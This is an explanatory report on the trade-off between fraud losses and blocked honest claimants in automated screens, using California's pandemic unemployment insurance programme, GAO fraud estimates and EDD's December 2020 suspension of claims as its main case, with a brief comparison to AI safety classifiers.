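# Tuning automated fraud screens when both attackers and legitimate claimants bear the errors

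## How unemployment claims were paid and screened when the pandemic began

An automated fraud screen is a set of computer checks that flags suspicious requests. Banks use them on card payments, and governments on applications for benefits. A screen can let a fraudster through or stop an honest person. Stricter checks usually let fewer fraudsters through but stop more honest people, so whoever runs the screen has to decide how much of each error to accept. Fraudsters complicate the decision by learning what triggers the checks and changing their methods.

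Unemployment insurance (UI) in the United States is a joint federal and state programme that pays part of lost wages to people who lose their jobs. Its record during the COVID-19 pandemic is a well-documented case of paying fraudulent claims while delaying valid ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, estimated in *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of the benefits that states paid during the pandemic. Meanwhile, many workers with valid claims waited weeks or months for money. California's record is unusually full because several official bodies examined its Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's UI programme.

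### From application to payment

A worker who loses a job in California files a claim with EDD online, on paper or by phone. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office report *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), workers qualify if they earned at least $1,300 in one quarter of a recent twelve-month period, lost their job through no fault of their own, and are able and available to take another. They receive about half their previous wages for up to 26 weeks. State law caps the payment at $450 a week, and the average is about $330.

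Automated checks begin as soon as the worker submits the online form. EDD's computers compare the claimant's name, date of birth and Social Security number with federal Social Security Administration records, and the driver's licence details with state Department of Motor Vehicles records. They also search EDD's own files for earlier claims. If the checks find no discrepancy and the form raises no question about eligibility, the system files the claim without human help and sends the claimant an estimate of the benefit. Otherwise it flags the claim as suspicious or incomplete, and a staff member has to review it. The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021), an audit of late payments, describes the same two routes.

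Many of the rules behind the flags were crude. In the summer of 2020, the governor sent a strike team into EDD to clear the backlog. *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka 2020) listed 22 identity rules that the team wanted EDD to retire or replace. Some flagged predictable problems, such as a mismatched date of birth or a dead person's Social Security number. Others flagged anyone with an out-of-state driver's licence, or no licence at all. One flagged claims when the connection to Social Security's records was down. Typing a middle initial that the Social Security file lacked could also trigger a flag. The 22 rules had sent 4.2 million claims to staff since the online system launched.

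An identity flag normally leads to a hold, which stops payment while staff check the claim. EDD mails the claimant a request for photo identification and one other document, such as proof of address or employment. State regulations gave the claimant ten days from the mailing date to reply or ask for more time, after which EDD decided using the information it had. If staff confirm the claimant's identity, EDD pays for the missed weeks. Richardson and Pahlka found that even when everything went well, EDD could not settle a manually processed claim in under 21 days, the point at which it starts to count a claim as part of its backlog.

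Besides checking identity, EDD writes to every business that employed the claimant in the previous 18 months. Any of them can dispute the claim, which leads to interviews with both sides. Once payments begin, the claimant must certify every two weeks that they still qualify, and EDD runs cross-matches, which compare claims with another database. The state auditor's companion report on fraud, also titled *Employment Development Department* (2021), described daily comparisons with California payroll data, weekly ones with nationwide payroll data and monthly ones with death records. These catch some errors that the first checks miss, but only after EDD has paid the claimant.

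A more basic weakness of the first checks was that a match with Social Security and licence records showed only that the details on a form belonged together, not that the person who typed them was their owner. An impostor with a complete and accurate set of stolen details could therefore pass, while the real owner of a slightly inconsistent set could not. Richardson and Pahlka made this point about the cases then in the news, including benefits paid in the names of prison inmates, where the claims had gone through the automatic route and so were never manually reviewed. In October 2020 EDD brought in ID.me, a commercial identity service, and required new online claimants to verify their identity there before filing.

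### Two kinds of fraud

The California State Auditor distinguished benefit fraud from impostor fraud. In benefit fraud, people claim under their own names and misreport their work or earnings. Usually, a worker files a legitimate claim and keeps collecting after finding a new job. Investigators can easily trace such a person, and because employers must report new hires to the state, the payroll cross-match tends to reveal the overlap between work and benefits. In impostor fraud, someone claims benefits under another person's identity, so investigators who trace the name on the claim find a victim.

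An identity check cannot catch benefit fraud, because the claimant really is the person named on the form. The payroll cross-match could expose both benefit fraud and identity theft. If someone stole the identity of a person who still had a job, the match showed that person earning wages and drawing benefits at the same time. EDD then wrote to the employer, who might reply that the employee had never stopped working and had never filed a claim. But this process was on paper, and staff did not stop payment until they had dealt with the reply.

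Before the pandemic, EDD had little experience with impostor fraud. In 2019 it investigated 14 such cases in UI, worth about $5.5 million. That year it recorded more than 110,000 overpayments due to fraud, totalling $116.8 million, or 2.3% of the benefits it paid. Most of these overpayments presumably went to workers who misreported under their own names, since EDD expected the claimants to repay the money.

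### What changed in spring 2020

California's unemployment rate rose from 4.3% in February 2020 to 16.2% in April. EDD received nearly 2.4 million claims that April, about 13 times as many as in April 2019.

In late March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, which created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), a temporary federal programme for self-employed and other workers outside regular UI. PUA originally offered up to 39 weeks of benefits, for weeks of unemployment from 27 January onwards, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Summary of the Unemployment Insurance (UI) provisions in Title II, Subtitle A*. For a regular claim, EDD has wage reports from employers and can ask the last employer what happened. Self-employed claimants have no employer to confirm their past wages or loss of work, and the Department of Labor instructed states to accept claimants' own certification that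 they met the requirements instead.

The same Act added $600 a week to benefits between 29 March and 25 July 2020, which nearly tripled the average regular payment. States also had to backdate PUA claims to the first week the claimant was eligible, which could be as early as February. A claim filed at the end of July and backdated to March could bring in 17 weeks of the supplement at once, or $10,200, on top of the underlying benefit. Backdating helped people such as a hairdresser who lost all income in March and could not get through to EDD until summer, but impostors also exploited it heavily. The U.S. Department of Labor explained in later guidance that Congress did not require documents proving employment or self-employment, or limit backdating, until December 2020.

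California loosened some controls on its own. In March the state's labour secretary directed EDD to pay certain claimants before deciding whether they met key eligibility requirements, and in April to temporarily stop collecting the certifications due every two weeks. The federal government had waived neither requirement. Both steps sped up payments and made it easier for people to misreport under their own names.

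The identity rules, though, kept flagging claims for manual review, where a queue formed. In the three months before the surge, EDD's system had filed only about 30% of claims automatically, according to the California State Auditor, but staff could handle the rest because there were few of them. Between March and September 2020, the automatic share rose to a little over half, but that still left 4.7 million claims for staff. In one week of August, Richardson and Pahlka counted an average of 24,147 claims a day going to staff who had never managed more than 2,400 a day. An experienced processor could finish 24 claims a day, so keeping up would have taken about a thousand of them, and training a new one took six months.

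### Measuring the two errors

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent, and runs them all through a screen. The figures below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Legitimate claims | 95 (false positives) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A **false positive** is a legitimate claim that the screen flags, and a **false negative** is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. The **base rate** is the share of all claims that are fraudulent (50 in 1,000, or 5%). The **false positive rate** is the share of all legitimate claims that the screen flags (95 in 950, or 10%). **Precision** is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent (40 in 135, or about 30%).

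People often confuse the last two, and the difference matters. This screen leaves 90% of honest claimants alone, as an official defending it could point out, but 70% of the people it stops are honest, as a critic could reply.

The **threshold** is the level of suspicion above which the screen flags a claim. If each claim gets a score from 0 to 100, the agency might flag everything above 80. Lowering the threshold to 60 might catch 45 of the 50 fraudulent claims instead of 40, but also flag 190 honest people instead of 95. EDD's identity rules were mostly yes-or-no tests that didn't produce a score, but switching a rule off has much the same effect as raising a threshold.

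*Fraud Deterrence and Detection Activities* (2021), from California's Employment Development Department, put fraud in 2020 at 0.74% of the money paid in regular unemployment insurance and 24.42% of the money paid in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. Shares of dollars can differ from shares of claims, but the gap is wide enough that one screen applied to both programmes would have had very different precision in each.

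The California State Auditor reported that just under 144,000 legitimate claimants failed to verify their identity through ID.me in its first eight weeks, about 20% of the legitimate claimants who tried. These figures depend on ID.me's own estimate of which failed attempts were fraudulent.

To estimate precision, Richardson and Pahlka looked at 183,167 identity cases from May to July 2020 and found that EDD's reviewers had judged 804 people to be impostors. That is 0.44%, although their report misprints it as 0.04%. They then halved the count because the state appeals board had overturned 53% of the identity decisions that claimants appealed. The halving is questionable, since people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Overseeing Improvements at the Employment Development Department During COVID-19* (2020), gave a rate similar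 to the halved one, with one fraudulent claim for every 500 that staff flagged for closer review. A larger uncertainty concerns the claimants who never answered EDD's letters, whose silence EDD staff took as a sign of fraud. Richardson and Pahlka thought that many of these people might have given up, or might have sent documents that were sitting in unopened mail. Precision could be very low or respectable, depending on how many of them were impostors.

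### Who bears each error

Public money covers the loss from a false negative. Regular UI is paid from a state fund financed by a payroll tax on employers, while the federal government paid for all of PUA. Impostor fraud also harms the person whose name is on the claim, who may get a tax form for benefits they never received or a demand to repay them. In the autumn of 2020, victims had little chance of reaching anyone who could fix this. EDD's only position for assessing fraud reports from the public became vacant in July, and the California State Auditor found that between April and October the department answered fewer than 2% of the reports submitted through its online portal.

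A false positive first harms the blocked claimant, who has just lost a job and now has no benefit either. A claimant who needs help with the documents has to reach someone, and early in the surge EDD's call centre answered fewer than 1% of calls. False positives also delay other claimants, because every legitimate claim in the manual queue takes staff time that could have gone to the next one.

Sometimes both errors affect the same person. After an impostor has claimed benefits under a stolen Social Security number, the number's real owner may lose their job and file a claim too. Three of EDD's rules existed to detect this conflict. They flagged the second claim, so the impostor's successful claim delayed the victim's benefits.

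### The same errors in AI safety classifiers

Companies that offer AI models to the public also run screens. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks users' messages to a model, or the model's replies, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Like EDD's computers, it has to infer who is asking and why from limited evidence. A nursing student and someone planning an attack may use identical words to ask how a dangerous virus spreads. Blocking the student is a false positive, while letting the attacker's request through is a false negative, and the people harmed may have no connection with the company or the user. The developer also has to choose a threshold, knowing that some users will rephrase a blocked request until it passes, which is called jailbreaking.

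## Estimating how much fraud got through

Whoever sets a threshold needs some idea of how often the screen makes each error. False negatives are hard to count because a fraudulent claim that passes every check looks like any other paid claim. Some are discovered later, when a victim complains or a cross-match shows that the claimant was dead, but many never are. Investigators have to estimate the total, because counting only proven fraud misses most of it and counting every suspicious payment includes honest claimants.

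### From a sample of payments to a national total

GAO's estimate of $100 billion to $135 billion covers the period from April 2020, the first full month in which all the programmes were paying, to May 2023, when the public health emergency ended. States paid about $900 billion in benefits over that period, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, so the estimate is 11% to 15% of the total.

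No agency could investigate every payment, so GAO studied a sample and projected the results. *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024) describes the PUA part of this work. GAO used 2,540 PUA payments that the Department of Labor had already drawn for its own analysis. The department's independent Office of Inspector General tested them for 18 indicators of fraud, such as one person claiming in several states or using a suspicious email address. One email address in the sample also appeared on more than 2,000 other payments. GAO then checked the sample against Social Security's death records, to look for claimants who had died, and against wage reports in the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database, to look for claimants with undeclared earnings.

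An indicator is only a warning sign, since thirty claims from one address might come from a crime ring or a block of flats. GAO therefore examined 260 of the 2,540 payments more closely. Its staff followed up the matches by reading the states' case files, discussing cases with the inspector general's office and looking up public information, including the size of the building at a suspicious address. They also checked claimants' personal details against Social Security records.

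One PUA claimant whose case GAO examined received more than $13,000 over 65 weeks. An unusually large number of other PUA claims gave the same address, a single-family house. The Social Security number had no connection with the paying state, and records showed a steady income in a state that did not border it. Any one of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but the combination is hard to explain. Other suspicious claims involved no obvious identity theft. One claimant said COVID-19 had closed a lawn-care business in early February 2020, when the state had no reported cases and no restrictions. The state paid more than $4,000 without checking.

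In these reviews, GAO counted a payment as fraudulent only if it showed more than one indicator or the claimant was dead, according to the rule quoted in The Washington Times (2023). Like a higher threshold on a screen, this rule avoids counting some honest claimants as fraudsters but misses fraudsters who set off only one indicator.

GAO used imputation to get from the sample to a national total, filling in missing values based on cases where the values are known. It also built an econometric model, a statistical model of how claims relate to economic conditions. Such a model can predict how many claims a given rise in unemployment should produce, so claims far above that number suggest fraud. GAO also calculated a 95% confidence interval to account for the possibility that the sample was unrepresentative by chance.

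As an invented example of how much chance can matter in a sample of this size, suppose reviewers judge 20% of 260 randomly chosen payments to be fraudulent. The standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 260, or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from about 15% to 25%. For a programme that paid out $300 billion, that range is about $30 billion wide. GAO's design was more complicated and drew on other data, but a range tens of billions of dollars wide is unsurprising.

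### Why the Department of Labor thought the range too high

The Department of Labor accepted that fraud had been rampant early in the pandemic, but it wrote in a letter of 28 August 2023 that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" (quoted in Government Executive, *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says*, 2023). Brent Parton, a senior official at the department, argued that GAO had relied too heavily on a small sample. According to The Washington Times, he also thought GAO had measured "fraud risk" rather than fraud.

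A small sample makes an estimate less precise, but it is as likely to make it too low as too high, and the confidence interval already accounts for this. Parton's point about fraud risk is more serious. No court or state agency had ruled on most of these payments, so the estimate depends on the judgement of GAO's reviewers. If they tended to mistake honest claimants for fraudsters, a bigger sample would not correct the error, and the confidence interval would not reflect it.

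GAO replied that it had required multiple indicators and put the sampled payments through several levels of manual review, and it believed that, if anything, it had missed fraud. In Federal News Network's *This line of federal improper spending is among the most galling*, a GAO director called the estimate "likely understated" because the agency lacked a full picture of the fraudulent cases it was sampling from.

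GAO's argument is stronger, but not conclusive. Its rule would catch few honest claimants, since they would have to be unlucky in several ways at once. An impostor who used the complete details of a living, unemployed person, with a new email address and bank account, might show no indicators. Only full investigations of a random sample of payments could measure how often the reviewers erred in each direction. GAO concluded that nobody will ever know the full extent of the fraud with certainty. It was still using the same range in July 2024.

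### What the other national figures include

Official bodies have published several other totals, and much of the disagreement between them comes from what they set out to count.

| Amount | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | State agencies, to March 2023 | Overpayments that states formally classed as fraud |
| $45.6 billion | Inspector general, September 2022 | Payments with at least one of four warning signs |
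| Over $60 billion | GAO, December 2022 | A cautious fraud rate from regular UI, applied to every programme |
| $76 billion | Inspector general, February 2023 | The central fraud rate from regular UI, applied to every programme |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO, September 2023 | Estimated fraud in every programme, using a PUA sample among other data |
| At least $191 billion | Inspector general, 2023 | All improper payments, including honest mistakes |

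The figure of over $60 billion is based on Benefit Accuracy Measurement, a routine check on regular UI. Each week, investigators in every state pick paid claims at random and reconstruct how the agency handled them. GAO reported an estimate from these reviews that fraud made up almost 8.6% of regular benefits, or about $8.5 billion, in the year to June 2021. To be cautious, GAO applied the lower end of the margin of error, 7.6%, to spending on all programmes. States had paid $878 billion by September 2022, so this gave about $67 billion, which GAO rounded down to the nearest $10 billion.

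The earlier estimate was meant as a rough lower limit. The reviews had stopped for three months at the start of the pandemic and did not cover PUA, where the risk of fraud was greatest. GAO's later range is therefore consistent with the earlier figure, even though news coverage described the estimate as having doubled.

The inspector general's $76 billion estimate is based on much the same evidence. It applies a rate of 8.57% to $888 billion of benefits, without GAO's allowance for sampling error. RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023), an opinion article, used the same rate to roughly estimate PUA fraud. It assumed that PUA claimants received about $330 billion, including the weekly supplements, and that claimants in other programmes received $570 billion. At 8.57%, fraud in those other programmes would be about $49 billion. Subtracting that from GAO's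 range leaves $51 billion to $86 billion for PUA, or 15% to 26% of the money its claimants received.

That calculation assigns the whole increase in GAO's estimate to PUA, which may be wrong, although GAO did find higher fraud rates in PUA than in the other programmes. The 24.42% that EDD reported for PUA in California in 2020 falls inside the range, but that figure also has problems.

The inspector general arrived at the $45.6 billion by searching payment records directly for four signs of fraud: people claiming in more than one state, Social Security numbers of the dead, Social Security numbers of federal prisoners, and suspicious email accounts. GAO pointed out that such a search errs both ways. Some of the flagged payments would turn out to be legitimate, and the search would miss any stolen identity that showed none of the four signs. The inspector general's investigators had seen thousands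 of claims that used stolen identities.

Improper payments are a wider category than fraud. They include any payment that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, so underpayments count, as do overpayments caused by a clerk's mistake. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud* warned against confusing the inspector general's $191 billion figure with a fraud estimate. The House Ways and Means Committee cited outside experts who put fraud at $400 billion, which would be close to half of all benefits paid and about three times the top of GAO's range.

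### What states identified and recovered

States had reported $55.8 billion in overpayments by 1 May 2023, according to GAO. They classed $5.3 billion of this as fraud and had recovered $1.2 billion of that amount. States had therefore formally identified about 4% to 5% of the fraud that GAO estimated, and recovered roughly 1%.

Part of the gap exists because a formal finding of fraud requires an investigation showing that the claimant deliberately misrepresented something, and states had limited staff for this. States also define fraud differently, so the same overpayment might count as fraud in one state and as an error in another. Some of the $50.5 billion that states classed as non-fraudulent may have been fraud. But reclassifying all of it would not close the gap, because the low end of GAO's range exceeds the total of all identified overpayments by more than $44 billion.

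Recovery is hardest when the fraudster used someone else's name. A state can ask a worker who misreported earnings to repay the money, or deduct it from later benefits, but in impostor fraud the person named on the claim never had the money. This may be why states recovered about 23% of the fraud they formally identified but so little of the estimated total. They recovered about 11% of the overpayments they did not class as fraud. States may waive repayment of those if the claimant did nothing wrong, but federal rules forbid waiving repayment of fraudulent ones.

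Criminal investigators also recovered some money. GAO told Congress in February 2023 that the inspector general's unemployment cases had produced $905 million in monetary results since April 2020, including restitution that courts had ordered but defendants had not necessarily paid. The total also includes money that banks returned to states, so it may overlap with the states' own figures. MeriTalk reported that the Justice Department had seized more than $1.4 billion by August 2023, but that figure covers pandemic fraud of all kinds.

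Some of the money was still on prepaid debit cards in 2026. In June, the inspector general called for one financial institution to freeze the funds on cards linked to fraudulent pandemic claims. *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Flags Millions in UI* (2026) reports more than $700 million in unemployment money on that institution's cards, based on a February assessment. The request was urgent because escheat laws require companies to hand abandoned property to state governments. The institution had handed over more than $376 million by February, and the inspector general estimated that another $500 million could follow by September.

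The sum on the cards is large compared with the $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments that all states had recovered by May 2023. But it includes all the unemployment money the institution held on prepaid cards, and some of that may belong to honest claimants who never spent it.

### California and the claimants who did not answer

The California State Auditor found that EDD had paid $10.4 billion on claims where it could not confirm the claimant's identity, a little over 9% of the $111 billion it had paid during the pandemic up to that point. The state later estimated fraud at about $20 billion, $18.7 billion of it in federal programmes and $1.3 billion in the state's regular UI programme.

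These estimates depend heavily on EDD's practice of counting claims as fraudulent when claimants did not answer its identity requests. Impostors have good reason not to answer. But some claimants gave up or sent replies that sat in unopened mail, and other honest people might have moved house, or found a job before the letter arrived and seen no point in replying. The practice mattered even more after EDD suspended a large number of claims in December 2020.

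Suppose EDD questions 1,000 claimants. Of these, 600 prove their identity, 20 turn out to be impostors and 380 never reply. The agency can conclude only that between 20 and 400 of the claimants are impostors. Under its rule, EDD would report 400. If it counted only the proven impostors, it would report 20, which is probably too low.

The agency can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the silent claimants, by telephoning them, contacting their past employers or comparing their details with other records. If it resolves 50 such cases and finds 15 impostors, it can estimate that 30% of the silent group are impostors. That makes 114 of the 380, or 134 with the 20 proven cases (all these figures are invented). Sampling takes much less work than investigating everyone, and it lets the agency measure the share of impostors instead of assuming it. The method works only if staff persist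 with the sampled cases, because giving up on claimants who are hard to reach would again leave the agency guessing how many of them are impostors.

The Legislative Analyst's Office thought fraud in California's regular unemployment insurance programme might have been as low as $100 million, one-thirteenth of the state's estimate. If so, more than 90% of the money the state labelled as fraud in that programme went to people who had not committed fraud.

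The same discount probably should not apply to the federal programmes. PUA's weaker checks and backdated payments attracted impostors, who probably made up a larger share of silent claimants there than in the regular programme. Applying the discount only to the regular programme would reduce the total from $20 billion to about $18.8 billion, because most of the money was federal. But it would cut the regular programme's base rate of fraud, measured in dollars, by more than 90%.

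The Department of Labor faced a similar problem when it reviewed PUA payments nationally, but it kept the uncertain cases separate. Federal News Network reported that the department found nearly 36% of PUA spending improper. RealClearPolicy broke the 35.9% rate down into overpayments (17.0%), underpayments (1.5%) and payments that reviewers could not confirm as valid (17.4%). Federal law requires agencies to treat a payment as improper if they lack the documents to judge it. Almost half of the rate therefore reflects missing evidence, and the department said not to read the figure as an estimate of fraud.

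Washington's state auditor also separated stronger evidence of fraud from weaker evidence. According to GAO, the auditor identified almost $643 million in claims that used stolen identities, and separately listed more than $460 million in claims that only had features associated with fraud. The distinction is useful because some claims in the second group may be legitimate. Colorado officials found that some were when they checked claims their own state auditor had flagged.

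## Counting the legitimate claimants who were blocked

Honest claimants whom a screen blocks can go uncounted, even though they have a reason to complain and so should be easier to count than impostors who get through. In California's largest suspension of payments, hundreds of thousands of people proved that they were entitled to benefits. A similar number never replied, and some of them were presumably entitled too.

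### The suspension of December 2020

In December 2020 the California Employment Development Department (EDD) hired the data company Thomson Reuters to look for fraud among claims it had already accepted. According to EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, the company's software can search for claimants who share a home or email address, or who have died. Nancy Farias, who later became EDD's director, told the news site CalMatters that the department had taken other states' advice and set its fraud filters "on the high end". The Santa Monica Daily Press reprinted the interview.

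The California Employment Development Department (EDD, 2021) wrote to the State Auditor that the review had covered all 9.7 million unique claims and led it to stop payment on 1.4 million. EDD had already paid $19.5 billion to the 1.2 million claimants whose identities it now doubted, an average of about $16,000 each. The auditor found it troubling that EDD had identified so many suspect claimants only after paying them.

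Some claimants discovered on New Year's Eve that EDD had suspended their accounts. The department announced the suspensions on Twitter the following Sunday and began sending notices on 6 January. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021) criticized EDD for not warning claimants or the Legislature, and said that nobody outside the department knew what criteria it had used. It suggested that EDD could have told claimants they had been flagged and given them three weeks to prove their identity before stopping their payments.

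CBS Sacramento's *EDD Suspends 'High Risk' Accounts To Weed Out Fraud* reported that most of the claimants had to verify their identity through ID.me, but EDD had not told the company how many to expect or when. Requests to ID.me rose by 300% after the tweet. The resulting queue was predictable, since waits had lengthened a month earlier when Arizona sent about a quarter of a million people through the same service. EDD extended its ten-day deadline to 30 days, but payments stayed suspended in the meantime.

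Early news coverage reported 1.4 million suspended claims, while the Legislative Analyst's Office later reported 1.1 million. The larger figure includes everyone whose payments EDD stopped. *Nearly 20 million state unemployment claims so far in COVID-19 pandemic*, in the Paso Robles Daily News, included an EDD announcement that divided these claimants into three groups. EDD sent 1.1 million of them to ID.me and mailed paper requests to another 100,000 who had no online account. The other 200,000 either received an eligibility questionnaire or learned that EDD had disqualified them.

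A still larger figure, 3.5 million, was the number of existing claims that EDD considered potentially fraudulent after the extra screening, according to CBS Sacramento's *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California*. It included nearly 2 million claims that EDD had already disqualified.

### What the results say about the screen

*State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* (Pacific Coast Business Times) gives EDD's results for the ID.me group as of 18 February 2021, six weeks after the first notices.

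| Status | Claimants | Share of 1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 | 37% |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 | 41% |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 | 6% |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 | 6% |
| Started but had not finished | 10,000 | 1% |
| Not accounted for | About 89,000 | 8% |

By September 2022, the number of legitimate claimants who had unfrozen their accounts by verifying their identity had risen to more than 600,000, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO Report Overview* (2022). Fewer than 500,000 of the 1.1 million people the screen stopped could therefore have been fraudulent, so its precision was at most about 45%.

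Precision would reach 45% only if every remaining claimant was an impostor, which is unlikely. The February count included 71,000 people who gave up or could not verify, and EDD's list of reasons for failure included unreadable photos, frozen credit reports and phone numbers registered to someone else. If legitimate claimants failed about 20% of the time, as they did in ID.me's first eight weeks, the 600,000 successes would imply about 150,000 legitimate failures, and precision would be at most 32%. It would be lower still if some of the people who never opened the email were legitimate.

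At the other extreme, if only the 67,000 known or suspected cases were fraudulent, precision was about 6%. The true figure is probably between 6% and 45%. Even 6% would be better than Richardson and Pahlka's 0.44% for EDD's old identity rules, a figure that also left out people who never replied.

Dividing 600,000 by all 9.7 million claims gives a minimum false positive rate of 6.2%. The true rate must be higher, because the denominator includes fraudulent claims and the numerator leaves out honest people who never verified.

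These calculations treat anyone who passed the identity check as legitimate. Some of the 600,000 may have misreported their earnings under their own names, which ID.me could not detect, and a few impostors may have passed the check. The calculations also leave out the nearly 2 million claims that EDD had disqualified before the suspension. If most of those were fraudulent, the screen's precision across all 3.5 million potentially fraudulent claims would be higher.

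EDD tested the Thomson Reuters software by comparing its flags with EDD's own final decisions on the claims, but did not publish the error rates. It credited the software with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. That is half of the 1.4 million suspensions and more than ten times the number of known or suspected cases in February, so it presumably includes many people who never replied. Because EDD treated silence as a sign of fraud, a test against its final decisions would tend to count a flag on an honest but silent claimant as correct.

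### Weeks without pay

A month into the suspension, hundreds of thousands of people had still received nothing, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*. They had to wait for a notice, get through ID.me's queue and then wait while EDD checked the rest of their eligibility, which could take another 7 to 10 days.

A legislator asked EDD how much money the suspended claimants had gone without. The department's director replied in February that EDD could not tell, because it did not know which of them would have qualified each week or which had gone back to work (California Labor and Workforce Development Agency, 2021).

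If 600,000 claimants who later proved legitimate each waited four weeks, EDD held back roughly $1.4 billion, or $2,300 per person. This estimate combines EDD's average benefit of about $282 a week with the $300 weekly supplement Congress had just added. Most of these claimants should eventually have received the money as back pay.

Late payment can still do lasting damage to a household with no savings. ABC10 also reported on a family that lost its car after EDD froze its account. A restaurant server in Encinitas told ABC 10News that she was using student loans to pay for food and other living costs (*EDD work completed on 99.9 percent of backlog*). She had received one of the paper requests and was still waiting for her benefits to start. A single mother in San Diego asked ABC7 how she was going to get through the rest of January. These interviews show the kinds of harm a hold can do, but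 not how common each was, and reporters tend to look for the people in most trouble. A survey of the 600,000 could have measured how many fell behind on rent or took on debt.

### The 3.4 million procedural disqualifications

The suspension affected people whom EDD had already been paying. A larger group lost their claims because EDD had no reply from them on file. Between the start of the pandemic and June 2021, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, on the grounds that the claimant had not responded to its requests for information. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that in nearly all of these cases, the claimant had not sent an identity document in time or EDD had been unable to process it. Mail was piling up unopened in EDD's offices at the time.

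The Legislature did not know about most of these disqualifications. A 2020 law required EDD to report each week how many workers it found ineligible, and the department reported 705,000 for the whole period. When the Legislative Analyst's Office asked about the difference, EDD explained that it had counted only people who failed the eligibility rules and left out those who failed a procedural requirement, even though they also went unpaid.

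The 3.4 million should not be added to the other totals because they probably include many of the nearly 2 million claims that EDD had disqualified before the December suspension, along with suspended claimants who later missed the verification deadline.

About 200,000 of the disqualified workers appealed, and the state appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of those cases. EDD had therefore wrongly disqualified about 156,000 people, all of whom had valid claims that a procedural rule had blocked. A reversal doesn't always mean that staff made a mistake, because the judge may have seen documents that EDD never received or never opened.

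The 78% comes from the 6% who chose to appeal, so it can't be applied to all 3.4 million to get about 2.7 million wrongful disqualifications. People with good documents had the most to gain from a hearing, and impostors had little reason to defend a false identity before a judge.

Suppose an agency disqualifies 1,000 people, of whom 300 are entitled to benefits and 700 are not. If 47 of the entitled people and 13 of the others appeal, and the judges decide every case correctly, then 47 of the 60 appeals (78%) succeed, even though only 30% of the disqualifications were wrong. These figures are invented, but the 6% appeal rate and 78% success rate match California's.

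The true number of wrongful disqualifications could be far above 156,000, because many people with good cases never appeal. Some find work, do not understand the notice, or cannot wait for a hearing. In September 2023, more than 130,000 Californians were waiting for an unemployment appeal, and the average wait was 137 days, according to federal data that CalMatters analysed and KQED published.

The same bias arises when an agency asks people for documents. In a separate exercise, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) sent about 1.4 million notices to recipients of Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), asking for proof that they had been employed or self-employed. By the time EDD reported the results, nearly one in five had replied, and it had found more than 90% of those who replied eligible, or about 18% of everyone notified. Claimants who had the right papers were presumably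 the most likely to send them, so the 90% rate is a poor guide to how many of the others were eligible.

### What random samples of denials show

Auditors can avoid this bias by choosing the cases themselves. In Benefit Accuracy Measurement, the weekly check behind GAO's early fraud estimate, investigators also sample three kinds of denial: those based on past earnings, on how the worker left the job, and on anything else, such as the worker's availability for a new job. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary* explains that investigators check the file, collect missing information and interview people again. They examine only the issue on which the state based its denial.

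O'Rourke (2025) compared California's 2023 results with the national ones in *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

| Reason for denial | Improper in California | Improper nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Past earnings | 25.6% | 11.3% |
| How the job ended | 23.1% | 11.1% |
| Anything else | 36.4% | 12.9% |

California's samples were small, with 128 to 136 cases of each kind. The simple formula for sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 45% around the 36.4% figure, and even the low end is more than twice the national rate. The U.S. Department of Labor warns against comparing states because their laws differ and complex rules produce more errors. Even without that comparison, California's results are poor, since roughly a quarter to a third of its denials were wrong.

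In 2023, California issued an estimated 157,000 denials over past earnings and 267,000 in the "anything else" group. At the rates above, about 137,000 of these denials were improper, in a year without a surge of claims. Some of the affected workers lost no money because EDD had already corrected the error, they turned out to be ineligible for another reason, or they had not claimed the weeks in question.

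Between 2019 and 2021, California's judges overturned more than half of the decisions that workers appealed, compared with less than a quarter in other states. The random samples, which don't depend on who appeals, also suggest that California gets more denials wrong. The gap in appeals is therefore probably not just a result of Californians being more selective about which decisions they appealed.

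When the audits were most needed, they paused for three months in 2020 and produced no results for the 2021 sample year. Even without these gaps, they would have missed most of the 600,000, because a hold that ends in payment does not produce a denial to sample.

### Late payments and unpaid benefits

The Legislative Analyst's Office measured delay by the share of first payments that took more than 21 days. In normal times, EDD pays 15% to 20% of new claimants late. The share rose to about 25% during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, and to between 30% and 50% during the pandemic. The office estimated that EDD delayed payments to roughly 5 million workers during the pandemic, which is consistent with those percentages. If 3.4 million disqualifications were a quarter of all claims, there were about 13.6 million claims, and 30% to 50% of those is 4.1 million to 6.8 million.

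Not all of the 5 million were false positives of a fraud screen. Employers' disputes and interviews about why a worker left a job also delay payments, as did the volume of claims in 2020. In other ways, the measure understates the harm. It leaves out people who won their benefits on appeal months later, and because it covers only first payments, it would miss most of the people caught in the December suspension, who had been receiving benefits for months.

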